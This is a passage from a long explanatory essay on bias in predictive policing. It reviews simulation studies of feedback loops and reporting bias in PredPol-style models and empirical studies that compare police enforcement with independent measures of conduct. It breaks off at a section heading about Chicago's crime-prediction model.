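Ensign and colleagues also found a way to stop the loop. Before a discovered crime goes into the data, the program draws lots and discards it with a probability equal to that region's share of patrols. Suppose that A currently gets 90% of patrols, and consider 1,000 days:

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| True crime rate per visit | 10% | 11% |
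| Days with a patrol | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 11 |
| Share of records kept | 10% | 90% |
| Records added to the data | 9 | 9.9 |

The raw count makes A look eight times as bad as B. After the lottery, the records are in the true ratio of 10 to 11. As the program repeats this, the urn moves towards the correct split. Residents' reports don't go through the lottery, because they don't depend on where the officer went.

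The same filter works on PredPol without changing the model's internal workings. Ensign and colleagues ran 300 one-year simulations. Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right ratio. With it, they stayed near the right ratio but were still noisy.

This counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim, since the filter changes only the data that go into the software and officers behave as before. But the filter needs data on how often patrols went to each region, which crime records don't contain. It also assumes that officers are equally likely to detect a given crime wherever they patrol. If officers in A stop everybody and officers in B ignore offences, the filtered records will settle at the wrong ratio, and the detection-rate formula implies that the error can't be detected from the records. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge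 that their solutions might fail without this assumption.

The filter also can't help in practice with a region that is never patrolled, because there are no discovered crimes to reweight. In the urn model, the officer's destination is always partly random, but a department that patrols only its top-ranked locations may leave most of a city unchecked.

### How much misrecording it takes

Feedback can skew a forecast, and so can crimes that officers record wrongly. *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (Brantingham, 2018) considers how much misrecording it would take to change PredPol's estimates. Brantingham is an anthropologist who co-founded PredPol.

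Brantingham expects the direction of the error to depend on whether officers are dealing with a victim or a suspect. Officers biased against a victim may play down the crime, for instance by recording a burglary as vandalism, while officers biased against a suspect may record a trespass as a burglary. Since police learn of most crimes from the public, he thinks playing down is the more common error, and it would lead to too little policing of the group the officers are biased against.

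His simulation has a single location and no feedback. He generated a sequence of 620 crimes from known parameters (μ = 0.5, θ = 0.6 and ω = 5), then removed between 2% and 20% of them at random and refitted the model. In a second experiment he added crimes in the same proportions. The estimated background rate fell as he removed crimes and rose as he added them. With one exception, the average estimates stayed within the range of ordinary variation until he had removed about 20% of the crimes. When he added crimes, the averages began to fall outside that range at about 5%.

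These thresholds are less reassuring than they seem. With only 620 crimes to learn from, the model's results vary widely by chance, and a smaller bias would be detectable in a larger dataset. A bias against one neighbourhood also skews results in the same direction every day, so it doesn't tend to cancel out over time as random errors do. Brantingham himself points out that patrols depend on how locations rank against each other. A small bias can put the 21st-ranked place on a list of twenty targets, while the top-ranked place will stay on the list almost regardless. He also concedes that uniformly random misrecording isn't realistic, and that the results might be quite different if errors fell on clusters of crimes.

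### Distortion from victims' reports

In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) let the errors differ between places. They used only crimes that victims report, the kind of data vendors say they rely on, so their study tests PredPol's defence more directly than the Oakland study does.

The simulation took its assumed true rates of crime and reporting from a survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, Colombia, in the first half of 2014. Across the city's 19 districts, the share of people who had been victims of a crime ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13% to 33%. The researchers generated six years of crimes to match these rates, then deleted the unreported ones. They trained a PredPol-style model on about four years of data and had it choose 50 hot spots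 a day, each one square kilometre, for 189 days. They repeated the simulation 50 times. It included no feedback from patrols to crimes or reports.

When the model was given data on all crimes, it predicted about the right number of hot spots in every district. When it was given only reported crimes, it shifted patrols towards districts where people report more. Usaquén had the highest rate of victimisation and the lowest rate of reporting, and it got 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims report, got 126.1%. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot.

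The distortion begins as reporting bias, in which the police play no part. If patrols followed the forecasts, it would become enforcement bias, with too little policing in some districts and too much in others. Akpinar and colleagues found no clear link between a district's wealth and its reporting rate, and Usaquén, one of the affected districts, is among the wealthiest in Bogotá.

The obvious correction is to divide each forecast by the district's reporting rate. In the simulation, this brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the model often chose the wrong cells. In Usaquén, where the reporting rate is 13%, each report counts as nearly eight crimes, so a cell that happens to produce one extra report looks much more dangerous than it is. A better correction would need a reporting rate for every cell, and no survey is that detailed. Surveys also tend to ask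 where victims live rather than where the crime took place.

The missing rates cannot be worked out from the records alone. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a method for flagging areas where reporting patterns differ from similar areas, but cautions that a flag is not an estimate of missing crime.

### Data or model

Akpinar and colleagues got much the same distortion from a simple moving average of past crimes, which suggests that the data caused it. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, concluded instead that the choice of model can create a biased feedback loop by itself. They asked how PredPol's method, which assumes that one crime makes another nearby more likely, would behave if that assumption were false.

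In the main simulation, crimes fell at random on a grid of 1,600 cells, so there were no true hot spots. About 30% of crimes entered the records by default, and the share rose in cells where the model forecast more crime, to represent a heavier police presence. A cell that happened to have a few extra crimes attracted more patrols, which then recorded more of its crimes. This feedback loop was visible by day 10. By day 48, the cells had separated into a heavily policed group and a lightly policed one, although crime was still spread evenly.

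Their other tests complicate the conclusion. In a small run in which patrols generated no records, the same model correctly treated random crime as background, and they attributed the loop to police dispatch guided by PredPol. The cells also failed to separate when patrols added few records compared with the default rate. A test on data resembling Kent's was inconclusive because there were too few crimes per cell. The model therefore created hot spots only when patrols added enough records in the places it flagged.

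This case is hard to classify as either enforcement bias or algorithmic bias. Enforcement in the simulation became uneven only when the model based a patrol plan on a chance cluster. The uneven enforcement then skewed the records, and any later model would inherit the problem.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because each found a distortion from a different source. Akpinar and colleagues simulated incomplete records without feedback, while Chapman and colleagues added feedback to records that were initially unbiased. To measure the model's effect, researchers would have to change only the model while keeping the true crimes and the feedback rule fixed, then keep the model and change the records. The choice of model would matter a great deal if the skew kept growing under some plausible models but stabilized under others, and would hardly matter if they all produced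 the same skew.

Akpinar and colleagues compared two models without feedback, and the two are similar, since both give most weight to recent crimes nearby. Chapman and colleagues tested only one model. *FairSense* (2025) adds feedback to a similar simulation by making crimes near predicted hot spots more likely to enter the records, and measures how unfairness between districts changes over time.

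### Baltimore: forecasts against ordinary hot-spot policing

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, come closer to the experiment that would settle the matter, because they ran three methods with feedback on the same data. They also compared PredPol with the ordinary hot-spot policing a force might otherwise do, in which commanders send patrols to places with a lot of past crime. They represented this with kernel density estimation (KDE), which smooths past crimes into a map without regard to their dates. One version used a month of records, and the other used about a year, to match PredPol.

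The assumed truth was Baltimore's own crime data. The simulation ran for 300 days from January 1, 2019, and each day the program placed officers, worked out which of that day's crimes they detected, and added those to the training data. If k officers were in a neighbourhood, the chance of detecting any given crime there was:

P(detected) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Semsar and colleagues set p, the chance that a single officer detects a crime, at 0.5. One officer therefore detects half of the neighbourhood's crimes, two detect 75% and three detect 87.5%. They simulated all eight combinations of 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and a 40% chance or no chance that a crime entered the data through a report. They averaged the results for each combination over 20 runs.

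PredPol did best on most measures. Over the 300 days, police using PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In five settings, PredPol had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in average police share. In six, it had the smallest racial gap in the ratio of police share to crime share and treated individual neighbourhoods most evenly. Switching from PredPol to ordinary hot-spot maps would not solve the problem, since the maps use the same records and were usually less fair.

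However, PredPol's results got worse over time in more of the settings:

| Settings, out of eight, in which the gap widened | PredPol | One-month KDE | Long-term KDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police share relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in average police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol's gaps also grew fastest on most measures, though the racial gap in police share usually grew fastest under the one-month KDE. The year-long KDE generally changed most slowly, and by the last day it detected the largest share of crimes in six settings. Semsar and colleagues warn that a longer simulation might reverse the ranking. They stopped at 300 days because real crime patterns shift over longer periods, which would make the effects of feedback hard to identify.

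Some racial gaps narrowed, but this did not necessarily mean that policing was becoming fairer. In those cases, patrols were shifting towards the group that had received less policing at the start. The gap would shrink until the two groups were level and might then reopen in the other direction.

Whether Black or White neighbourhoods were over-policed depended on the type of crime and sometimes on the method. With aggravated assaults, the neighbourhoods that the three methods most often over-policed were all Black, apart from Downtown. With all crimes, most of the neighbourhoods that PredPol most often over-policed were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton, but White neighbourhoods were a minority of those that the two KDE versions over-policed. Patrols tended to drift towards White neighbourhoods in these settings, but Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most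 of the simulations. The Oakland result, in which patrols concentrated on Black neighbourhoods, is therefore not a general property of the method.

Semsar and colleagues conclude that "both data and model matter" as sources of bias. Different models produced different degrees of unfairness from the same records, and changing the records could reverse the direction of the same model's bias. This is better evidence on the question than either earlier study provides. It undercuts HRDAG's claim that any reasonable model would have made very similar predictions, at least once feedback is running. Changing the model altered which neighbourhoods were over-policed, how severely and how quickly, but all three methods over-policed some neighbourhoods.

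The feedback rule probably exaggerates the loop. It implausibly assumes that one officer detects half of all the crimes in a neighbourhood, and in four of the settings new records came only from patrols. The simulation also gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, which removes the distortion found in Bogotá. As in the other simulations, patrols do not prevent any crime. If real patrols deter crime, the records for a targeted area may fall and the model may send officers elsewhere, which would weaken the loop. Field trials, such as one in Los Angeles, are a better guide to how patrols affect the records.

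The biggest weakness, which Semsar and colleagues acknowledge, is that the simulation treats police records as the true crimes. They count a neighbourhood as over-policed if its share of officers is higher than its share of recorded crime. If Baltimore's police had been recording a larger fraction of offences in Black neighbourhoods than in White ones, the true share of crime in White neighbourhoods would be higher than the simulation assumes. Some of the apparent over-policing of Mount Vernon or Canton might then disappear, and over-policing in Black neighbourhoods would be worse than it looks.

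## Measuring enforcement against independent evidence of conduct

Real cities have no complete list of crimes like the one inside a simulation, so researchers who want to measure enforcement bias need a substitute. The usual design takes enforcement from police records and conduct from another source, such as a survey, victims' accounts or a driver's phone. Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, use this design to compare the detection rates of two groups, which they call enforcement rates:

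enforcement ratio = enforcement rate (Black) / enforcement rate (white)

A ratio of 2 means that the same amount of illegal activity was twice as likely to enter the records if the offender was Black.

The benchmark can be inaccurate without distorting the comparison between groups, as long as it is off by the same proportion for both. If survey respondents of both races report only half of their drug use, the enforcement rate relative to reported use comes out twice as high as it should for each race, and the ratio between the two rates is unaffected. If only one group underreports its use, the ratio is wrong.

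The benchmark must be independent of the enforcement being tested. In *On Racial Disparities in Recent Fatal Police Shootings*, Mentch (2019) compared the race of people US police shot dead with the make-up of the local population, and then with local arrests. The racial disparity was overwhelming against the first benchmark and much smaller against the second. This may be because police shoot people of each race roughly in proportion to how often they confront suspects of that race. But if police arrest Black people too readily, the arrest figures already contain some of the bias, and using them as the benchmark hides it.

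### What stop records leave out

Another problem is that police records describe only the people officers chose to deal with. Suppose 200 white and 200 minority drivers speed past a patrol car, half of each group seriously and half slightly. Officers stop every serious speeder, but they stop slight speeders only if they belong to a minority. They then ticket 80 of the white drivers they stopped, 90 of the serious minority speeders and 30 of the slight ones.

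| | White drivers | Minority drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding | 200 | 200 |
| Stopped | 100 | 200 |
| Ticketed | 80 | 120 |
| Tickets per stop | 80% | 60% |
| Tickets per speeding driver | 40% | 60% |

An analyst with only the stop records would conclude that the officers were lenient towards minority drivers, although a speeding minority driver was 1.5 times as likely to get a ticket as a speeding white driver. The political scientists Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo showed in 2020 that analysts who take such records at face value can substantially underestimate bias in what officers do after a stop. Johann Gaebler, Sharad Goel and others have since argued that this bias can still be measured if the records include everything that influenced the later decision. In the example, the records would only need to include the severity of the speeding to show that officers ticketed 90%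 of serious minority speeders and 80% of serious white speeders.

But adding columns to the data cannot show how many drivers the officers let pass. The officers also fill in the columns. The economists Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello found that Florida Highway Patrol officers gave white drivers a discount by writing down lower speeds for them.

Records can still help researchers study decisions made after the stop. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) covered more than 60 million stops by state patrols, and its results suggest that officers search Black and Hispanic drivers on less evidence than white drivers. To test for bias in the decision to stop someone, researchers sometimes compare stops in daylight with stops after dark, when officers can't see a person's race as easily. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (2026) uses this comparison in an analysis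 of New York City's stop-and-frisk records and concludes that police favoured white people. It notes that visibility also changes how police work, so a difference between day and night doesn't reflect bias alone.

### Marijuana and what users tell surveys

Butcher and colleagues took their police data from the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), through which police agencies report individual incidents to the FBI. They used only cases in which the sole offence was using, possessing or buying marijuana, from 2,083 counties between 2017 and 2019. Their benchmark was a national health survey that asks people on how many of the past 30 days they used marijuana. The survey data didn't show where respondents lived, so the researchers calculated average use by race, sex, age and poverty status, and applied those averages to each county's population.

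They repeated the analysis with a narrower benchmark, the number of days on which people bought marijuana in a public place. The table shows how many counties had an enforcement ratio in each range:

| Benchmark | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.25 | Above 1.25 | Above 2 (included in previous column) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of use | 38 | 385 | 1,660 | 1,494 |
| Days of buying in public | 372 | 717 | 994 | 574 |

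The enforcement rate was more than twice as high for Black people in about 70% of the counties when measured against use, and in 28% when measured against public purchases. The drop reflects different buying habits. Among male users aged 18 to 25 and above the poverty line, Black men bought on ten days a month and white men on seven. Black men were also more likely to buy in public (about 35%, against 20% of white men) and to buy from a stranger.

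The national cannabis figures described earlier showed no excess of Black arrests when arrests were compared with purchases. At the county level, a large gap remains in hundreds of counties but disappears or reverses in many others. Butcher and colleagues conclude that, at the least, police concentrate on more visible conduct rather than more illegal conduct, and that this disproportionately affects Black people. This is enforcement bias if all cannabis use, whether at home or on a street corner, counts as comparable conduct.

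Some of their other results suggest that public buying isn't the whole explanation. The ratio was about 3.5 for incidents in the street but still 2.5 for incidents in a residence. They also found similar gaps for alcohol. The enforcement rate for drink-driving was more than twice as high for Black people in 73% of counties with data, and the same was true for drunkenness in 62%. Marijuana purchases can't explain those gaps, although Black drinkers might be more visible to police for some other reason.

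Legalising marijuana did not close the gap. Police recorded fewer incidents afterward in all six states that legalised it during the 2010s and had enough data, but the enforcement ratio rose in four. Public and underage use generally remained illegal, and Black users may be more likely to use marijuana in public.

The estimates rely on people reporting their drug use honestly. Some evidence suggests that Black respondents understate theirs more, which would inflate the ratio, but Butcher and colleagues think the likely difference is too small to account for the results. The method also assumes that people of the same race, age, sex and income use marijuana equally often in every county. In rural counties, a few incidents can change the ratio substantially. The ratio was above 2 in 1,494 counties, and the researchers could be statistically confident of that in 1,118 of them.

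### Violent crime and what victims report

Victims of violence have usually seen the offender, so their descriptions can serve as a benchmark for arrests. Riccardo Fogliato, who also led the sensitivity analysis of COMPAS, used them in a study with another group. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported to NIBRS between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. For each type of offence, the researchers calculated the share of incidents that led to an arrest:

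| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

Police were clearly more likely to arrest white offenders for robbery and assault, the opposite of the gap for marijuana. There was little difference for murder and rape.

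Much of the gap comes from where offenders live. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Each city's police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white one, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan. In most of the states, police forces that dealt with a larger share of Black offenders tended to have lower arrest rates.

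Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. Police may put less effort into less serious violence when the victims are Black, which criminologists call benign neglect. That would be enforcement bias through too little enforcement, and it would most directly harm Black victims. Alternatively, residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them find the offender. The low arrest rate would then be closer to reporting bias, although heavy-handed policing in the past may have caused the distrust. The data don't record how much witnesses cooperated, so researchers can't use them to tell the two explanations apart.

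The researchers also used a regression to try to separate the effect of race from the circumstances of each crime. For robbery, the odds of arrest were about 27% higher for white offenders than for Black offenders. For assault, the difference was only 3% or 4%. The researchers advise against reading these figures as causal, because the estimates changed with the mix of cases. When the victim was white, white offenders were typically more likely to be arrested than Black offenders, but this association weakened or reversed when the victim was Black. Fogliato and colleagues also cite a study by Lantz and Wenger of crimes that a Black person and a white person committed together. The Black offender was slightly more likely to be arrested.

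Victims' descriptions are less independent evidence than a health survey because they reach researchers through police files. Some forces may leave out incidents that never led to an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look high. Victims can also be mistaken. Police learned of only about two in five violent victimisations in 2019, so the study misses any bias in which offences reach them.

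### Speeding and what phones record

Speeding is the offence that researchers can come closest to measuring directly. For *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025), Pradhi Aggarwal and colleagues obtained location data from August 2017 to August 2020 on 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. They calculated each driver's speed from the distance between readings ten seconds apart. They then matched the drivers to state records of speeding tickets, which let them compare ticketed drivers with others who had driven just as fast without being stopped.

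Minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely to get a ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and they paid 23% to 34% more in fines. Because the comparison includes drivers whether or not police stopped them, it avoids the selection problem in stop records. It also does not rely on the speeds officers recorded.

The absolute difference is small, at roughly one extra ticket in 28 years of full-time driving, but officers had little opportunity to discriminate in most of the readings. The drivers were not speeding in 85% of them and were only slightly over the limit in another 11%. Almost all of the difference must therefore come from the remaining 3% or so.

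Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the gap to animus, meaning that some officers prefer to punish minority drivers, because they found no evidence that differences in accidents or repeat offences could explain the gap. The evidence for animus is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. The Ford School of Public Policy reports in *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) that the analysis rests on only about 1,400 speeding tickets. With so few, it could easily miss a modest difference in repeat offending. The researchers also had to infer race for most drivers, using a model trained on the 45.7% who were registered voters. Lyft drivers have a strong incentive to drive carefully, and the Becker Friedman Institute says in a summary of the research that the results may not apply outside Lyft or Florida.

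The Florida study examines how officers treat different drivers under similar conditions, but provides less evidence about which roads they watch. In *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) looked at places instead. They compared speeds from about 25 million trips by 270,000 drivers in ten US cities with nearly 800,000 police stops for speeding, counting a driver as speeding at 15 kilometres per hour or more over the limit.

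The share of driving time that people spent speeding had almost no relationship with the racial make-up of a police beat, but enforcement often did. On average, a beat where 75% of residents were non-white had about 20% more speeding stops than a beat where 75% were white, after accounting for driving. The difference varied widely between cities. By the same calculation, the mostly non-white beat had nearly three times as many stops in Mesa, Arizona, but about 45% fewer in Houston. The Houston result is fragile because it disappeared when the researchers used a different statistical model.

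Police in all ten cities made between 56% and 76% of their speeding stops in areas with just 10% of the residents. A department that happens to choose roads in a mostly Black or mostly white district can create a large racial gap in stops without any officer treating two drivers differently. Cai and colleagues stress that their results don't establish discriminatory intent.

The driving data didn't include drivers' race, so the study can't show the race of those speeding in each beat. The people who supplied the data may also drive more safely than average. In Mesa, the stops date from 2014 to 2016 and the driving data from 2019 and early 2020, so the comparison assumes that driving habits hadn't changed much. The findings don't extend to other traffic offences. Mostly non-white beats had more stops overall in all ten cities, but the researchers had no independent count of offences such as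 broken taillights to compare with the stops.

### Where police spend their time

Other studies measure police presence, which determines how many offences officers can notice. US police forces rarely publish these data, so Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, inferred them from the phones of nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large cities. They looked for phones that regularly went from a home to a police station, moved around the city for some hours, and returned to the station and then home. They added up the hours these phones spent in each neighbourhood of roughly 1,000 residents over ten months of 2017, leaving out movement above 50 miles per hour.

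Officers spent 3.6% more time in a neighbourhood for every additional 10 percentage points in its share of Black residents. Within cities, the difference was about 5.3%, or 3.4% after controlling for population, income, education, homicides and similar factors. Hispanic neighbourhoods showed a comparable gap, but the gap for Asian neighbourhoods disappeared.

In six cities the researchers could also locate arrests, which allowed them to split the arrest gap into two parts:

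arrests = officer-hours × arrests per officer-hour

Among neighbourhoods with similar characteristics, differences in officer-hours accounted for about 55% of the Black-white gap in arrests. The other 45% arose because officers made more arrests per hour in neighbourhoods with more Black residents. If these estimates are right and nothing else changed, evening out patrols would remove only about half of the gap.

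Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data*, measured police presence in New York City using 24.8 million images from cameras in ride-hail cars. They labelled 9,449 images by hand to train a model to recognise police vehicles, which it found in 233,596 images. They used the model's known error rates to correct the estimate for each area, and checked that the model worked about equally well across demographic groups. Their main analysis used the 20.8 million images from October and November 2020, which covered the city most evenly.

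The level of police vehicle deployment was almost 20 times as high in the most heavily policed neighbourhood as in the least. Police vehicles were common both in wealthy, dense commercial districts and in poorer neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents. The cameras couldn't capture officers on foot or streets that police had closed to traffic for a protest. Franchi and colleagues argue that police forces should publish where they deploy.

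The extra police presence may still be justified. In *Where Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Policing Come From*, Neil and MacDonald (2022) examined six US cities between 2014 and 2019 and found that arrests cluster where police record a lot of crime. Typically, about 30% of the Black-white gap in arrest rates came from the 5% of small areas with the most recorded crime. Because of segregation and poverty, Black people are more likely to live in such areas, so police who respond to crime will produce racial disparities even if they treat everyone alike.

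Patrols generate some recorded crime, so recorded crime is not a fully independent measure of the need for policing. Chen and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using homicides, which are hard for police to overlook, but a neighbourhood with many burglaries and few killings may look over-policed when it isn't. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) instead compares emergency calls with police stops in New York and New Orleans, though a mismatch between the two may reflect reporting bias, enforcement bias or both.

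### Clear cases and disputed ones

The clearest evidence of enforcement bias concerns offences that police discover for themselves. For marijuana, the gap is large and widespread if all use counts as comparable conduct, and much of the remaining disagreement is about how much of the gap visibility explains. For speeding, the Florida result is strong because it compares individual drivers at the same measured speed. In the ten-city study, the kinds of neighbourhood with the most enforcement differ between cities, so an analyst needs to measure the direction of the bias in each city.

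For violent crime, most of the dispute is over how much of the gap in arrests reflects a gap in offending. The Sentencing Project, a US group that campaigns against mass incarceration, accepts in *One in Five* that rates of certain violent and property crimes are higher among African Americans, and cites concentrated disadvantage as a cause. The data on 16 states don't indicate that police generally over-arrest Black people for reported violence, but they also don't show that arrests are an equally accurate record of it across racial groups. Property crime is harder to judge because victims of burglary or car theft often don't see the offender.

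The same neighbourhood may have too much enforcement of one kind and too little of another. Chen and colleagues found more officers in Black neighbourhoods, while Fogliato and colleagues found fewer arrests for assault and robbery in places with more Black offenders. The studies cover different cities and years, but their results are compatible, because more patrols will find more drug and traffic offences but may do little to solve an assault reported afterward. Applying a single correction to all of a group's arrests would therefore be a mistake, since the count might need to go down for drug offences and up for robbery.

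Much less is known about how far these gaps carry over into predictions. In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, which uses "algorithmic bias" in the broad sense, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) reviewed the large literature on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime. They described several ways skewed arrest records could bias a risk assessment instrument, but found that few researchers had tried to measure the effect.

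## The Chicago study that used a crime-prediction model to detect enforcement bias

Rotaru and colleagues used a crime-prediction model to look for bias in Chicago's policing, whereas most research on crime prediction examines how biased records affect a model. They added imaginary crimes to the city's records, had the model predict how many arrests would follow, and compared rich neighbourhoods with poor ones. Predicted arrests rose in many wealthier areas and fell across most of the rest of the city. The researchers concluded that when crime goes up, police protect wealthy neighbourhoods at the expense of poor ones. Critics of predictive policing usually have the opposite complaint, that police do too much in poor neighbourhoods.

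The group developed the argument over about three years. Li, Huang and colleagues presented the first version in *Long-range Event-level Prediction and Response Simulation for Urban Crime and Global Terrorism* (2019). Rotaru and colleagues followed with a preprint in 2021, and the 2022 journal version added two checks that do not rely on the model.

### Crime reports as a benchmark for arrests

The data come from Chicago's public crime log, which records the time, place and type of each incident and the number of people arrested. The researchers used two categories, violent crime (homicide, assault and battery) and property crime (burglary, theft and vehicle theft), and modelled arrests for those crimes separately. They left out drug offences. According to the University of Chicago's *Algorithm predicts crime a week in advance, but reveals bias*, the researchers chose crimes that people are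 likely to report even where they distrust the police, and that are less prone to enforcement bias than drug crimes or traffic stops.

Reports of these crimes can serve as a benchmark for arrests because most come from the public, while the police make the arrests. If reports and arrests change at different rates, the police response may have changed. The researchers also compared changes rather than levels, which removes the error from underreporting as long as residents remain equally willing to report. If they report only half of all burglaries, for example, a 10% rise in burglary still produces a 10% rise in reports.

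The researchers divided the city into tiles about 1,000 feet across, each covering a little under four city blocks. They dropped tiles where fewer than 5% of days had a recorded event, which left 2,205. For each tile and day, the model uses three yes-or-no entries for whether there was a violent crime, a property crime and an arrest, so a day with five arrests counts the same as a day with one. For the main results, the researchers trained the model on records from 2014 to 2016 and tested it on 2017.

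### How the network learns

The model combines a very large number of small predictors. Each one uses the history of one kind of event in one tile to predict one kind of event in the same tile or another after a fixed delay. For instance, a predictor might use violent crimes in one tile to estimate the chance of a property crime in a tile across the city 30 days later.

To build a predictor, the program groups histories in the first tile that were followed by a similar chance of an event in the second. An example in the preprint has four groups. The chance of an event in the second tile is between 11% and 16% in three of them and 42% in the fourth. To make a prediction, the program identifies which group the recent history belongs to and uses that group's chance.

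With three kinds of event in 2,205 tiles, there are 6,615 histories. Pairing each with every other and with itself, at every delay from 0 to 60 days, gives almost 2.7 billion possible predictors, and most of them are useless. Huang, Rotaru and colleagues, in *Event-level prediction of urban crime reveals a signature of enforcement bias*, describe how the program discards these. It calculates how much the first tile's history reduces the uncertainty about the second:

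γ = 1 − (uncertainty about the target, given the source) / (uncertainty about the target)

A γ of 0 means the source is no help, and 1 means it removes all uncertainty. The researchers kept the predictors with a γ of at least 0.01, about 62 million. For each target, a standard regression method then weighted every remaining predictor and added up the results. Fitting the Chicago model took about 200,000 hours of processor time.

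Unlike PredPol's method, this model does not assume that crime spreads to nearby places, and some of the links it found were between places about six miles apart. It also has no inputs for race or income, although the records it learns from may reflect both.

The model forecast crime well. It scored about 0.90 a week ahead on the accuracy measure described earlier for COMPAS, adapted here to compare days with and without a crime. Simple forecasts from each tile's own history scored about 0.70. The University of Chicago's announcement calls this "about 90% accuracy", which is misleading. Rotaru and colleagues do report a conventional accuracy of 93% for property crime in Chicago, but a model that never predicted a property crime would do about as well, because the recorded rate was only about 7% per tile per day.

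All these figures are for crimes. The test for police bias depends on how well the model predicts arrests, which is a separate matter.

### Adding crimes that never happened

Li and colleagues explain that the program adds imaginary crimes by changing some of the crime-free days in a tile's daily record, chosen at random, into days with a crime. If a tile had crimes on 20 of 100 days, a 10% increase means two more such days, so each of the 80 crime-free days gets a 2.5% chance of changing. The model then predicts arrests a week ahead from the altered record, and the researchers compare these predictions with the original ones.

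They tried increases of 1% to 10%. The results for 10% were:

| | Violent crime up 10% | Property crime up 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average change where predicted arrests rose | +15.3% | +17.9% |
| Average change where predicted arrests fell | −36.3% | −36.4% |
| Average change across the city | about −30% | about −30% |

The rises were concentrated in well-off areas, mainly the quarter of neighbourhoods with the lowest scores on a hardship index, which combines measures such as poverty, unemployment and income. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the exercise for 2014, 2015 and 2016.

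They also ran a regression in which a higher hardship index went with a larger fall in arrests, after accounting for six social and economic indicators. That result is hard to interpret because the index combines those same six indicators. The maps of rises and falls are clearer evidence of what the model predicts.

The researchers' explanation is that police have limited resources and give priority to wealthy areas. Ishanu Chattopadhyay, the senior author, said in the university's announcement that making more arrests in a wealthy area draws resources away from poorer ones. Li and colleagues had called this "a possible explanation", but the 2021 preprint states it as fact.

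The explanation fits the direction of the changes better than their size. If the city-wide figure is a simple average of the rises and falls, the places where arrests rose account for only about 12% of the total. In that case, predicted arrests fell by roughly 15 for every one gained. Moving officers from poor areas to rich ones could explain this only if each extra arrest in a rich area took as much police time as 15 arrests in a poor one. Something else probably contributed to the fall, either in the city or in the model.

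One possible explanation is the model's forecast of crime. In the same simulations, adding property crimes reduced predicted violent crime, and adding violent crimes reduced predicted property crime. Rotaru and colleagues report that these reductions seemed largest in areas that already had a lot of crime, which tend to be poorer. If the model predicts fewer crimes in a neighbourhood, it will usually predict fewer arrests there too, even if the police are as likely as before to arrest each suspect. The simulations measured the number of days with an arrest, not arrests per crime, so they can't rule out this explanation.

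Li and colleagues instead interpreted the reductions as support for "broken windows" policing, the theory that cracking down on minor offences prevents serious ones. They reasoned that police who pursue property crime more aggressively will record more of it, and the model associates more recorded property crime with less violence. Researchers have therefore used the same kind of simulation both as an argument for stricter policing and as evidence of police neglect. Both conclusions assume that the city would respond to extra crimes as the model does.

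The model learned which events tend to follow which, and a pattern can be useful for prediction without showing what would happen if somebody intervened. A falling barometer predicts rain, for example, but forcing its needle down doesn't bring rain. The preprint treats one tile's ability to predict another as a sign of causal influence, but in the journal version the researchers accept that they cannot infer causation from these data.

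Another difficulty is that the program adds crimes to the records, but Li and colleagues describe no matching changes to the arrest records. If the arrests stay the same, a smaller share of the crimes in the altered history lead to arrest, and the model might simply project that lower share into the future. It might also respond oddly to crimes scattered at random, because it learned from the patterns in real crimes.

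### Checks without the model

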